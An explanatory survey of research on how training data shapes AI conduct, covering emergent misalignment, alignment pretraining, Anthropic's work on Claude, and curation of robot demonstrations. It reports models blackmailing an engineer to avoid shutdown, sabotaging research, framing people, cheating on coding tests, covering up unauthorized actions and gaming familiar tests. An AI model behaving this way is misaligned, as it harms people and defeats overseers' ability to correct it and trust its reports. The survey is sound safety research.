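Text and code can change how an agent acts even when they contain no examples of agents acting. For example, the demographic biases of hiring and lending models come partly from what people wrote about one another. Researchers have also produced broader misconduct by fine-tuning models on bad code or advice and by changing how AI is described in their pretraining text.

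### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on conversations in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions. Some answers advocated enslaving humans. The effect, which Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered and named emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

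Two control experiments narrow down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, so coding practice alone does not produce it. Fine-tuning on insecure code presented as educational did not have the effect either. In the notation of behaviour cloning, the target $a$ was flawed code in both the harmful and the educational data, but the situation $h$ in which the assistant wrote it differed. An assistant that supplies a flawed program for a security class is being helpful, while one that slips the same flaw into a customer's software is harming the customer. The models seem to have learned something about what kind of assistant would write such code.

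Training on bad advice can also make models misbehave. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four open models on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, and fine-tuned other copies on good answers from the same field. They asked each model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and had another language model grade the 240 responses. A response counted as misaligned only if it was harmful and reasonably coherent. The models trained on harmful answers gave misaligned responses 17% to 35% of the time. None of the copies trained on good answers gave more than one misaligned response out of 240.

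These tests measure what a model writes in reply to a question, not what it would do with access to someone's email or files.

### An evil persona, or closeness to the training data

One explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, including villains, and that harmful fine-tuning brings a bad one forward. Vetter and colleagues tested this with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity into many thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to a particular theme. For each feature $i$ they compared its average activation in the two fine-tuned copies on the same 44 prompts:

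$$\Delta_i = \bar a_i^{\text{harmful}} - \bar a_i^{\text{good}}.$$

Most of the features that shifted had no obvious link to misconduct. But in all four models, harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules). It weakened features for refusal, safety and the model's identity as an assistant.

To test whether these features cause the behaviour, the researchers added them to the internal state of well-behaved models, much as Tripathy and Buckmann did with race in mortgage decisions. Of 126 features they chose by theme, 25 produced coherent misalignment. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, responds to requests for an "evil" or "uncensored" assistant. Amplifying it made 62% of responses misaligned, compared with 35% after the most effective harmful fine-tuning. Amplifying a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty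 had the opposite effect, reducing misaligned responses in a misaligned Gemma 2 from 27.5% to 1.25%.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* rejects the idea of a general evil persona. Its main evidence is the correlation, mentioned earlier in connection with games, between harm and a prompt's closeness to the training data. The researchers measure distance as

$$d(x) = 1 - \cos\big(\phi(x),\, \mu\big),$$

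where $\phi(x)$ is the model's internal representation of prompt $x$ before fine-tuning and $\mu$ is the average representation of the training prompts.

The format of the data also matters. The researchers rewrote bad medical advice as code functions and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. On average, the code versions were about half as effective as the advice versions at producing misaligned answers. The test questions resemble requests for advice, which fits the distance account.

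Another experiment suggests that different datasets cause misalignment through different internal mechanisms. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing that model's own "misalignment direction" lowered its misalignment rate from 4.48% to 1.30%. Removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code from the same medical-advice model raised the rate to 15.28%.

The direct comparison with an evil persona is less convincing because it averages very different models. Models simply instructed to be evil showed an average correlation between distance and harm close to zero, against −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code. But the correlation under the evil instruction was −0.66 in Olmo, as strong as after fine-tuning, and +0.69 in Gemma.

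Both accounts may be partly right, because fine-tuning could strengthen a harmful persona mainly in settings that resemble the training data. A developer who tests a fine-tuned model only on topics far from that data may miss the change, so the tests should also include prompts similar to the data in subject and format.

### Whether human-written text has the same effect

Language models generated the flawed code and bad advice in these experiments. According to Vetter and colleagues, they also generated every other fine-tuning dataset known to cause emergent misalignment. Whether in-the-wild text could cause it too is therefore an open question.

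To find out, they searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features. They found fan pages about fictional villains, accounts of abuse and control, and sarcastic blog posts about politics. For each of three features, they selected about a thousand documents, cleaned them, and paired each with an invented request that the document could answer. The highest rate of misaligned responses after fine-tuning on these pairs was 4.58%, and about a third of all responses in that run were incoherent.

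GPT-4o-mini then wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same documents. Models trained on these pairs gave misaligned responses up to 10.8% of the time, with little loss of coherence.

Part of that effect came from the rewriting. In Gemma 3, pairs inspired by randomly chosen documents produced a rate of 3.96%, against 10.42% for pairs inspired by the selected ones. In Gemma 2, the rates were 3.75% and 6.25%. Vetter and colleagues conclude that the documents' content contributed more than the rewriting did. This holds for Gemma 3, but in Gemma 2 the pairs inspired by random documents produced more than half of the effect.

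This is only slightly reassuring about ordinary web text. A blog post is an odd reply to a user's question, and the mismatch may have made the models incoherent before they could become harmful. The experiment did not test bad answers that people had written to actual questions, such as forum replies recommending a dangerous treatment. The search also finds documents that activate a feature, which may not be the ones that created it during pretraining, and it used an open collection rather than the models' undisclosed data.

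### Pretraining on documents about AI

Measuring how pretraining text affects a model requires changing the text and training the model again. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this for text about AI in *Alignment Pretraining*. The web contains many novels, news stories and technical papers in which AI systems deceive people or resist being shut down. A model that learns from this text and is then told it is an AI may predict that it should behave the same way, which the researchers call self-fulfilling misalignment.

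They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of better material in a stage called midtraining. One model was trained on the ordinary text. For another, a blocklist removed documents that discussed AI or portrayed non-human minds as hostile, about 9% of the pretraining data. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, that described AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

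The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make the successor faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. Tice and colleagues drew 2,671 scenarios from articles and similar sources, and generated about 2,800 good and 2,800 bad documents for each of these. They generated none for the other 1,503, which came from textbooks. All the models later went through the same post-training, which did not include reinforcement learning. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action. For the figures after post-training, the prompt described the model as helpful, honest and harmless.

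| Pretraining text | Articles, before | Textbooks, before | Articles, after | Textbooks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
| AI text removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
| Bad AI conduct added | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% |
| Good AI conduct added | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 7.1% |

Documents about well-behaved AIs had a large effect, which extended to the textbook scenarios and persisted through post-training. The effect also appeared when the documents were added only in a short extra stage at the end of pretraining. That stage used about a tenth as many documents and gave 9.4% on the article scenarios after post-training.

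The evidence that bad documents do harm is harder to interpret. Random guessing would score 50%, so the model trained on ordinary text (44.7%) and the one trained with added documents about bad conduct (50.8%) both scored near chance. The model trained on ordinary text also had the strongest tendency to pick an option by its position. Each question appeared with its options in both orders, so this tendency pulls a score towards 50% whatever the model has learned about AI. Some of the benefit of removing AI text may therefore come from weaker position bias.

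Varying when the bad documents were added provides better evidence. When Tice and colleagues added them only during midtraining, the model chose the harmful action in 67% of the article scenarios, and when they added them in a short final stage, it did so in 74%. Both rates are well above chance. After post-training, they fell to 42% and 43%, still higher than the rate for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model that had seen bad documents throughout pretraining ended up at 20.9%, lower than the ordinary-text model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for post-training to target, but they have no clear explanation.

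They trained each version only once, at a cost of roughly $35,000, so some of these odd results could be chance differences between runs. The models were also far smaller than leading ones and could not carry out long tasks with tools, so the test measures which action a model picks from a list. A model can also score low without the special documents. OLMo 2, a public model of similar size trained without them, chose the harmful action in 7.7% of the article scenarios with the same prompt.

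### The same documents in a larger model

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of Tice and colleagues' documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 of the good documents, another on the same number of bad ones, and a third on neither. It then trained all three in mathematics, coding and reasoning through further fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but left out safety training because that could have hidden the documents' effect.

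On Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the model trained on good documents and the one trained on bad documents mostly behaved alike, and both did at least as well as the third. The good documents led to less blackmail in one fictional scenario, while the bad documents led to better answers on a benchmark of difficult moral trade-offs.

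The agent tests included opportunities to break rules secretly and coding problems that a model could pass only by cheating. The three models' average results on these tests did not differ significantly.

For agents, this result matters more than the multiple-choice rates. The documents clearly changed what a model picked from a list, but they did not reliably change what an agent did. The experiment doesn't rule out an effect from more text, earlier exposure or a different kind of document. It used about 340 million tokens of one dataset, and safety training might have strengthened the effect of the good documents.

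### Teaching a model why

In fictional dilemmas that gave a model a goal and some tools, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to a gap in safety training. Almost all of that training was ordinary chat, so when the model had to act on its own, it behaved the way pretraining had taught it to expect an AI to behave. They think those expectations probably came from science fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits the explanation but does not show that science fiction is the cause.

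They first tried to fix this by generating scenarios similar to the tests, keeping about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not misbehave, and training on those. This reduced misbehaviour surprisingly little. The table gives average rates of misbehaviour across three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Added training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
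|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with responses that explain the ethics | About 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same explained responses | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% or less |

To generate the explained responses, the researchers gave the model extra instructions, such as to be open about uncertainty and to respect rules, then removed those instructions before training. The assistant resisted temptation in both sets of transcripts, so the improvement from 15% to 3% came from how it explained itself.

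In the advice data, the AI takes no actions. A user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight, and the assistant helps the user think it through. Training on these conversations still changed how the model behaved when it had tools and could itself reach a goal by such means. The quality of the answers was essential. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to follow its constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%.

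Training on texts about the constitution, together with fictional stories of AIs behaving well, also helped, reducing blackmail from 65% to 19%. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations and explained what the AI was thinking. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning in a smaller Claude model.

Tice and colleagues had also tried stories, with poor results. Their models were much smaller than Anthropic's, and much of the text in their stories was plot and scenery. OpenAI's documents described isolated choices by invented AIs instead of one consistent character, as Anthropic's did. Any of these differences could explain why Anthropic's approach worked better, but no experiment has separated their effects.

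### Good scores on a familiar test

Kutasov and colleagues also used a broader automated assessment of how a model behaves in situations other than the three tests. Training on scenarios like the tests reduced misbehaviour in the tests but did not improve the results on this assessment. The model trained on advice did best in the assessment's overall category for misaligned behaviour, and its training used a small fraction of the data.

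A likely reason is that the model learns a shortcut, as the robots that looked at the wall did. If every training scenario combines a strong goal, a threat and a tempting secret, a model can learn to behave well whenever it meets that combination. It then passes any test built the same way, so passing doesn't show whether it learned anything more general. Advice about users' dilemmas doesn't share that structure, so a model has to learn more from it than how to recognise a pattern.

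Anthropic saw something similar in its released models. It trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the tests, and the model's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in unfamiliar situations, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios. The two models differ in other ways, so the controlled experiments are better evidence. Kutasov and colleagues still consider direct training sensible for a narrow fault, such as a single jailbreak. They warn that using it for a broad fault makes the test unreliable as a warning sign and leaves most of the problem in place.

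Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team was less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AI systems had aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and had tried to cover up unauthorized actions.

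The two statements are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training carries over to some unfamiliar tests, and they acknowledged that their tests could miss other dangerous situations. Lindsey was judging what usually happens, based on newer models and real incidents, but gave no rate. Lindsey also reports that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. That makes it harder to tell whether a model that declines to blackmail someone does so for the reasons it was taught.

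### Removing bad examples or adding good ones

Tice and colleagues compared the two remedies. Removing AI text lowered harmful choices in the article scenarios by about 14 percentage points before post-training, while adding good documents lowered them by about 36. After post-training, the reductions were 6 and 24 points. Doing both brought the final rate of harmful choices to 7.3%, only slightly lower than the 9.3% from good documents alone. They conclude that filtering is not worthwhile if good examples are available, because it is complicated at scale and discards useful text.

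However, the comparison was biased towards adding documents, because the filter was a general blocklist while the added documents described situations like those in the test, with thousands written for each article scenario. In OpenAI's tests of agents, the good documents had no overall advantage even over the bad ones. Kutasov and colleagues provide stronger support for adding examples, because their advice and stories were unlike the tests, but they did not try removing anything.

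Developers who fine-tune a model on collected answers should still check them and remove the harmful ones. A few thousand harmful answers were enough to cause emergent misalignment, and Tice and colleagues found that good documents in pretraining did not protect a model from it. Checking a few thousand answers is also much more practical than searching a large part of the web for bad documents.

### Knowing what bad conduct looks like

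One argument against removing too much is that it could make a model less safe. A model has to recognise an action as harmful to refuse it, and a model trained without any examples of an AI deceiving someone may not recognise when it is about to do so. Many of Tice and colleagues' good documents describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it. Tice and colleagues also cite earlier findings that some toxic text in pretraining helps a model represent toxic output and ends up making it safer.

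After Claude was trained on the advice data, its written reasoning in the blackmail test listed blackmail as the first option, described it as manipulative and a violation of privacy, and ended with a decision to accept being shut down. Arguing against blackmail in this way required knowledge of what blackmail is.

The model trained on bad documents throughout pretraining ended with a low rate, which is some evidence for the argument. But the models given those documents late had high rates, and this counts against any simple version of it. Ordinary web text already contains plenty of bad conduct, so the argument is a reason to keep some of it and a much weaker reason to add more.

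How the training data presents misconduct probably matters more than how much of it the data contains. In Betley and colleagues' experiment, training on insecure code passed off as normal help made models misbehave, but training on insecure code written for a lesson did not. Tice and colleagues suggest adding context to existing descriptions of AI misconduct, which would keep the information without presenting the behaviour as normal for an AI.

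The argument does not extend to detailed instructions. A model can understand that evading a monitor is wrong without knowing how the monitor works. Tice and colleagues suggest that some text may still be worth removing, such as detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning.

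## Selecting, filtering and labelling demonstrations

Developers of robot policies also have to decide whether to remove bad examples or keep them with some explanation. Movements are harder to sort than text because developers can't find a clumsy grasp with a keyword blocklist, as they can documents about deceptive AI. Researchers have therefore developed scores that automatically rank datasets, recordings or single moments. Most of these scores estimate how much a piece of data helps a policy finish its task, so they may not reflect damage or unfairness at all.

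### Weighting whole datasets

Open X-Embodiment and similar collections combine many smaller datasets, and a developer has to choose how often to train on each. *Re-Mix* (2024) sets these weights automatically, according to how badly a policy still fits each dataset. The method trains a reference policy on an ordinary mixture, then trains a second policy while adjusting the weights. If $\ell_k(\theta)$ is the second policy's loss on dataset $k$ and $\ell_k(\text{ref})$ is the reference policy's, the objective is

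$$\min_\theta \max_\alpha \sum_k \alpha_k\big[\ell_k(\theta) - \ell_k(\text{ref})\big],$$

where the weights $\alpha_k$ sum to one. Weight moves to the datasets with the largest gap between the two losses. Subtracting the reference loss matters because some recordings are so erratic that no policy can predict them well, and they would otherwise attract most of the weight.

On two kinds of robot arm, policies trained with these weights performed 38% better than policies trained on a simple balance of the datasets, and 32% better than those trained with weights chosen by human experts. The weights also let the researchers discard three quarters of the data with little loss in performance. The search requires a lot of computing, since each of its two policies takes as much as the final one. *ProMix* (2026) puts the search at 192 GPU-hours for a model with 7 billion parameters, and describes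 one that needs less computing and has a statistically similar success rate.

Weighting whole datasets is too coarse to remove a bad habit that is common within one of them. If the hurried and careful warehouse operators had contributed to the same dataset, 70% of its recordings would show a loose grip, whatever weight the dataset was given.

### Scoring predictability and smoothness

To rank individual recordings, Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, measure how much the situation $S$ reveals about the action $A$:

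$$I(S;A) = H(A) - H(A \mid S).$$

The first term is high when the recordings contain many different actions, and the second is low when the action is predictable from the situation. Suppose a robot has four equally common actions, so $H(A)$ is 2 bits. If the situation always determines the action, the score is 2 bits. If every situation leaves two equally likely actions, the score falls to 1 bit. A robot that always does the same thing is predictable but scores 0, because its actions have no variety.

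Hejna and colleagues compress the images and movements into short lists of numbers, estimate the score from how closely the recordings cluster, and rate each demonstration by its average contribution to that score. They filter whole demonstrations rather than single moments because the exact time to close a gripper is hard to predict but essential to the task. This raised success by 5% to 10% on RoboMimic, a set of simulated tasks with demonstrators of varying skill. On a real task, putting a pen in a cup, training on all the data worked slightly better than filtering.

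The method assumes that every demonstration succeeded, and Hejna and colleagues warn that it may favour long pauses, which are very predictable. Consistent carelessness is also predictable, and the formula does not take into account what happens to the object, so operators who always use a loose grip could score as well as those who always use a firm one.

In *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026) propose a much faster score meant to measure smoothness. They reason that jerky movements contain more high frequencies, so they split the gripper's path into frequencies and add up the power at all of them. This takes about 10 seconds per dataset, compared with five hours for mutual information. By design, the score does not account for whether the demonstrator completed the task.

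The published formula has a problem. For a path $x(t)$ with $T$ time steps and frequency components $X(\Omega)$, a standard result called Parseval's theorem gives

$$\sum_{\Omega} |X(\Omega)|^2 = T\sum_{t=1}^{T} |x(t)|^2.$$

The right-hand side depends on how long the recording lasts and how far the gripper is from the origin of its coordinates, not on smoothness. If the researchers' software follows the formula, the score mostly ranks short demonstrations above long ones. This ranking could still work well, because unskilled operators tend to take longer. The paper compares the score with path length and jerkiness, but not with duration.

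A preference for speed could also reduce some people's influence on a robot. Sojib and colleagues asked five residents of a retirement facility, most of them in their eighties, to teach π0.5 to open a microwave. Removing the worst-scoring 40% of each person's recordings raised average success from 15% to 38%. The filter compared each resident's recordings only with one another, so everyone lost the same share. But if older people supplied 20% of a pooled dataset and the filter kept 30% of their recordings and 60% overall, their share would fall to 10%, just as CLIP-based filtering shrinks some groups' share of web images.

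### Tracing success back to individual recordings

A demonstration can look good and still make a policy worse. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, therefore estimate each demonstration's effect on the policy's results. They train a policy on all the data, let it attempt the task, and give each attempt $\tau$ a return $R(\tau)$ of +1 for success or −1 for failure. For every action in those attempts, they estimate how much each moment of a demonstration $\xi$ made the policy more likely to take it. The demonstration's score is

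$$\Psi(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\frac{R(\tau)}{T}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\ \sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\psi\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\right],$$

where $T$ is the number of steps in an attempt and $\psi$ is the influence of one recorded action on one action the robot took. Agia and colleagues calculate $\psi$ from the network's gradients, so they don't have to retrain the policy without each demonstration.

The invented example below scores three recordings from a dataset of 100, all of which show someone putting a box on a shelf. The robot makes four attempts. Each number is the double sum divided by $T$, so it measures how strongly a recording encouraged the robot's actions in that attempt.

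| Recording | Attempt 1: success | Attempt 2: success | Attempt 3: success | Attempt 4: failure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 | (6 + 6 + 1 − 1) / 4 = 3 |
| Careful | 1 | 1 | 6 | 2 | (1 + 1 + 6 − 2) / 4 = 1.5 |
| Fumbling | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 | (1 + 1 + 0 − 6) / 4 = −1 |

The fast recording ranks first and the fumbling one last. Removing a recording changes the expected return by about $-\Psi/n$, where $n$ is the number of recordings. Removing the fast one would lower it by 0.03. Returns run from −1 to +1, so this is a drop of 1.5 percentage points in the success rate.

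Agia and colleagues selected demonstrations by influence and matched leading results on RoboMimic with less than a third of the data. They also tested the method on a task where a policy could learn a shortcut from the background colour. A real robot had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally or, if another book lay on top, vertically. Most of the horizontal demonstrations had a white background, and the policy often pulled horizontally when it saw one, even if there was a book on top, which then fell. Filtering by influence raised success from 44% to 84%.

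In another test, two thirds of the demonstrations involved sliding a bin under a shelf, and the rest involved picking it up first. When the researchers changed how the bin's weight was distributed, sliding became unreliable and the original policy failed every time. Influence-based filtering raised success to between 84% and 88%. Mutual-information scoring did not help, because it rated the more varied pick-up demonstrations as lower in quality. A fault can lower a demonstration's influence score only if it appears in the test attempts, so the scores revealed this weakness only because the researchers had run the policy with the altered bin.

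Sojib and colleagues obtained worse results with CUPID. Across eight simulated comparisons in which each method discarded half the data, policies trained on CUPID's selection averaged 53% success, compared with 58% for unfiltered data and 71% for data selected by mutual information. Discarding half may have been too much. Agia and colleagues had already found that removing almost any demonstration hurt performance on one RoboMimic task, but that another needed only about 15% of its data.

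*DataMIL* (Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2025) selects data from large existing collections to help a robot with a particular new task. The simplest version trains policies on many random subsets and measures how well each performs. It then uses regression to give every piece of data a score, so that the sum of a subset's scores predicts how well a policy trained on it will perform. For larger policies, it estimates the scores from gradients. On 50 simulated tasks, the selected data improved performance by 10% over the best earlier selection methods. On real robots, the method found useful recordings in Open X-Embodiment even for a robot that did not appear in it. The method takes several times as much computing as training on everything.

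Dass and colleagues usually replace the success rate with a measure of how accurately the policy predicts a few demonstrations of the new task, which avoids running a real robot thousands of times. If those demonstrations are careless, the method will select data that helps a policy predict careless actions. Careful demonstrations might steer the selection towards careful data without anyone having to measure damage, though Dass and colleagues did not test this.

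### Removing stalled and repeated moments

A good recording may contain a bad moment, such as a failed grasp followed by a successful one. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SCIZOR*, remove such moments and keep the rest. They train a network to look at two frames and estimate how much time normally separates them. The timestamps in the recordings supply the right answers, so nobody has to label anything. For a stretch that lasted $T$ seconds but shows only $T_p$ seconds' worth of progress, the score is

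$$V = T - T_p.$$

Two seconds of fumbling that achieve what normally takes half a second would score 1.5. The method spreads these scores over individual moments, blends in the average score for the whole recording, and removes moments that score above a threshold. It also removes stretches whose images and actions both nearly duplicate those of another stretch.

SCIZOR raised success rates by an average of 15.4 percentage points across three benchmarks. Most of that came from one set of real-robot tasks, which gained 32.9 points, while the other two benchmarks gained 5.4 and 8.1. Among the stretches that the progress score had flagged, Zhang and colleagues most often found slow motion, failed manipulation and pauses.

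The filter may remove careful movements and keep risky ones, because an operator who slows down to pass a wineglass makes less progress per second than one who sweeps past it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes steady progress and may mishandle tasks such as stirring food or waiting for it to cook. Jang and colleagues found that VLAs move even when nobody has given them a task, and removing pauses from the data could make this worse.

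In *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026) try to find the moments that need the most precision. They train an adversary to add small errors to a policy's actions, and score each moment by how much the worst such error raises the chance of failure. In a hammering task, the score peaked just before the gripper closed on the handle. Training more heavily on high-scoring moments improved success. But passing the wineglass would score low if breaking it did not count as failure.

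### Recordings with the wrong instruction

A flawless movement can still teach the wrong behaviour if its label is wrong, for example if a recording of someone closing an oven is labelled "open the oven". None of the scores above measures whether the label matches the movement. *Auditing Instruction—Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (Holk, Takanami and colleagues, August 2026) describes an audit that checks for this mismatch.

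Their method compares each recording with its 30 nearest neighbours and with the average recording of every task. It does this separately for each camera and for the robot's own joint readings, which gives a probability $p_m(y)$ for each task $y$ from each source $m$. It then combines the sources:

$$\log p(y) = \sum_m r_m \log p_m(y) + \text{constant}.$$

The reliability $r_m$ is near 1 when a source clearly indicates one task and near 0 when it doesn't distinguish between tasks, such as when something blocks a camera. If the most probable task differs from the recording's label, the method flags the recording and suggests a new label.

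Holk and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 30% of the recordings in two real-robot datasets. When the audit caught a wrong label, its suggested replacement was right 94.9% of the time in one dataset and 97.9% in the other. They then trained policies on tabletop tasks with a paper and a mug, and gave each policy 80 attempts.

| Treatment of flagged recordings | Overall success | Success at placing the object |
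|---|---|---|
| Left unchanged | 73.8% | 50% |
| Removed | 78.8% | 40% |
| Relabelled | 90.0% | 65% |

Removing the mislabelled recordings produced four more successes than leaving them alone, which could easily be chance. Relabelling them produced thirteen more. The recorded movements were sound, so discarding them gave the policy less practice, most visibly at placing objects.

The audit also reduced reliance on shortcuts. On one group of LIBERO tasks, removing the flagged recordings did not improve ordinary success, but it cut grasps of the wrong object from 40.3% to 14.3% when the instruction named a different object from the one that usually went with the scene. This is probably because wrong labels make the instruction a less reliable guide than the scene, so a policy trained on them learns to follow the scene.

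The researchers introduced these errors themselves, and natural ones may be harder to find. The method also needs a fixed list of tasks and mostly correct labels, so it would tend to accept a mistake that most labellers made. It checks only whether the instruction fits the movement, so a correctly labelled recording of someone breaking a glass would pass. Deliberately corrupted recordings are another reason for developers to check where their data came from.

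### Discarding poor recordings or tagging them

Lee and colleagues' Atari agent got worse without its bad examples, because it had learned from them what poor play leads to. Yan, Gong and colleagues tested whether robot policies benefit from bad examples in a similar way in *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining* (October 2026). They used 5,000 simulated demonstrations by volunteers and other online contributors, who sometimes hesitated or took detours. They trained three VLAs on this data and then on a smaller set of demonstrations for 24 target tasks.

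The researchers defined a recording's quality as the share of its moments that were followed by progress towards the goal. They compared ordinary training with three ways of using this score. One gave better data more weight, and another discarded the worse half. The third kept all the data but tagged each instruction with a quality from 1 to 5, and the researchers then ran the robot with instructions tagged 5.

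With one tag for each whole recording, success rose from 57.4% to 58.0% for π0.5, from 5.1% to 8.8% for SmolVLA and from 25.8% to 27.8% for X-VLA. These gains are fragile. The gain for π0.5 is seven more successes in 1,200 attempts. When Yan and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds per model, tagging beat ordinary training in six of nine runs, tied in one and did worse in two.

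Whether tagging or discarding worked better depended on the model. SmolVLA generally did best with tags, and π0.5 did better with tags or weights than with half its data removed. X-VLA did better with filtering than with tags under every definition of quality the researchers tried. On a real robot, pretraining π0.5 on a larger set of simulated recordings mattered far more than tagging them. π0.5 succeeded in 9.6% of attempts without this pretraining, 31.7% (76 of 240) with ordinary pretraining and 32.5% (78 of 240) with tagged pretraining.

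For a developer worried about conduct, tagging recordings has an advantage over permanently discarding them, because the developer can add new labels as people notice new faults. Tice and colleagues similarly suggest adding context to text about AI misconduct instead of deleting it. Yan and colleagues note that π0.7, a later model in the π0 series, is also trained with labels for speed and mistakes.

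However, a tag can help only with what it measures, and the hurried warehouse operators' recordings could score a 5 because the operators make steady progress. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their labels do not explicitly encode safety and may undervalue preparation and recovery. They compared the scores with human judgements, but the judges marked unproductive moments rather than dangerous ones.

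### Demonstrations for robots with safety filters

Developers can also leave harm prevention to a safety filter, which is separate software that changes a policy's commands just before the robot carries them out. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, examined in November 2026 what demonstrations a policy needs in order to work with one. Their filter finds the smallest change to a proposed action $a$ that keeps the gripper away from an obstacle:

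$$a_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{\tilde a}\ \tfrac12\|\tilde a - a\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,\tilde a) + \alpha\big(h(x)\big) \ge 0.$$

Here $h(x)$ measures the separation between gripper and obstacle, $\dot h$ is how fast that separation changes, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function. The maximum allowed approach speed falls as the gripper gets closer to the obstacle.

However, the filter pushes the robot off the paths it learned and into situations missing from its demonstrations. Huang and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm with an obstacle in its way. The policies each learned from 200 demonstrations, but of different kinds. The table shows how often π0.5 finished the task without a collision in 20 attempts.

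| Demonstrations | Safety filter | Sponge into basket | Closing a drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path | Off | 0% | 0% |
| Direct path | On | 5% | 5% |
| Varied paths, no obstacle in the way | On | 65% | 75% |
| Several ways round an obstacle | On | 75% | 90% |

Huang and colleagues describe the improvement as a rise from 0% to 90%, which combines the effects of the filter and the demonstrations. With the filter on throughout, better demonstrations raised the drawer result from 5% to 90% for π0.5 and from 40% to 90% for GR00T.

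The demonstrations could not replace the filter. Without it, the policy trained on varied paths avoided collisions in 80% of sponge attempts, and the policy trained on ways round an obstacle did so in 65%. These rates fell to 50% and 35% with unfamiliar obstacles. The filter protects only what $h$ describes, so it would not stop the robot from crushing the sponge or spilling a drink.

These results are also a reason not to filter too strictly for predictability or speed. When demonstrators take different routes past the same point, the next action is harder to predict, and detours take longer. Mutual-information scoring or a progress filter might therefore discard the recordings that let a robot recover after its safety filter intervenes.

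### Adding harm to the score

In the shelf example, suppose the robot broke a glass in attempts 1 and 2. The original score does not change, because both attempts still succeeded. A developer could instead subtract a penalty from the return, like the damage penalty in OopsieVerse's reward:

$$R_w(\tau) = R(\tau) - w\,d(\tau),$$

where $d$ is 1 if the robot broke a glass and 0 otherwise, and $w$ sets how much the breakage counts. The influence numbers stay the same, but the scores become:

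| Recording | $w = 0$ | $w = 1$ | $w = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| Careful | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fumbling | −1 | −1.5 | −2 |

The careful recording ranks first once $w$ exceeds 0.6, and the fast one drops to last once $w$ exceeds 1.6. This change would be simple to make in CUPID, because its formula works with any numerical return. Dass and colleagues likewise note that their framework can use measures other than success. OopsieVerse's filter already selects demonstrations by damage, but it uses the damage done during each recording, whereas an influence score would estimate how the recording affects the damage the trained robot later causes.

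Rare harms would be easy to miss. Agia and colleagues used 25 attempts to score the data for each real-robot task. A harm that occurs in 2% of attempts would be absent from about 60% of sets of 25 attempts, and the penalty would then have no effect on the ranking.

Unfairness needs a different measure, because it usually appears only when someone compares how the robot treats different people. Suppose a robot hands objects to people who stand and people who use wheelchairs. A developer could calculate a recording's influence on success for each group. If the scores were +3 for standing users and −1 for wheelchair users, the average over equal numbers of attempts would be +1, so an ordinary filter would keep the recording. But its influence on the gap between the groups would be 3 − (−1) = 4, so it would make the robot less fair. A developer should check both the average and the gap, since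 a filter that considered only the gap could narrow it by making the robot worse for standing users.

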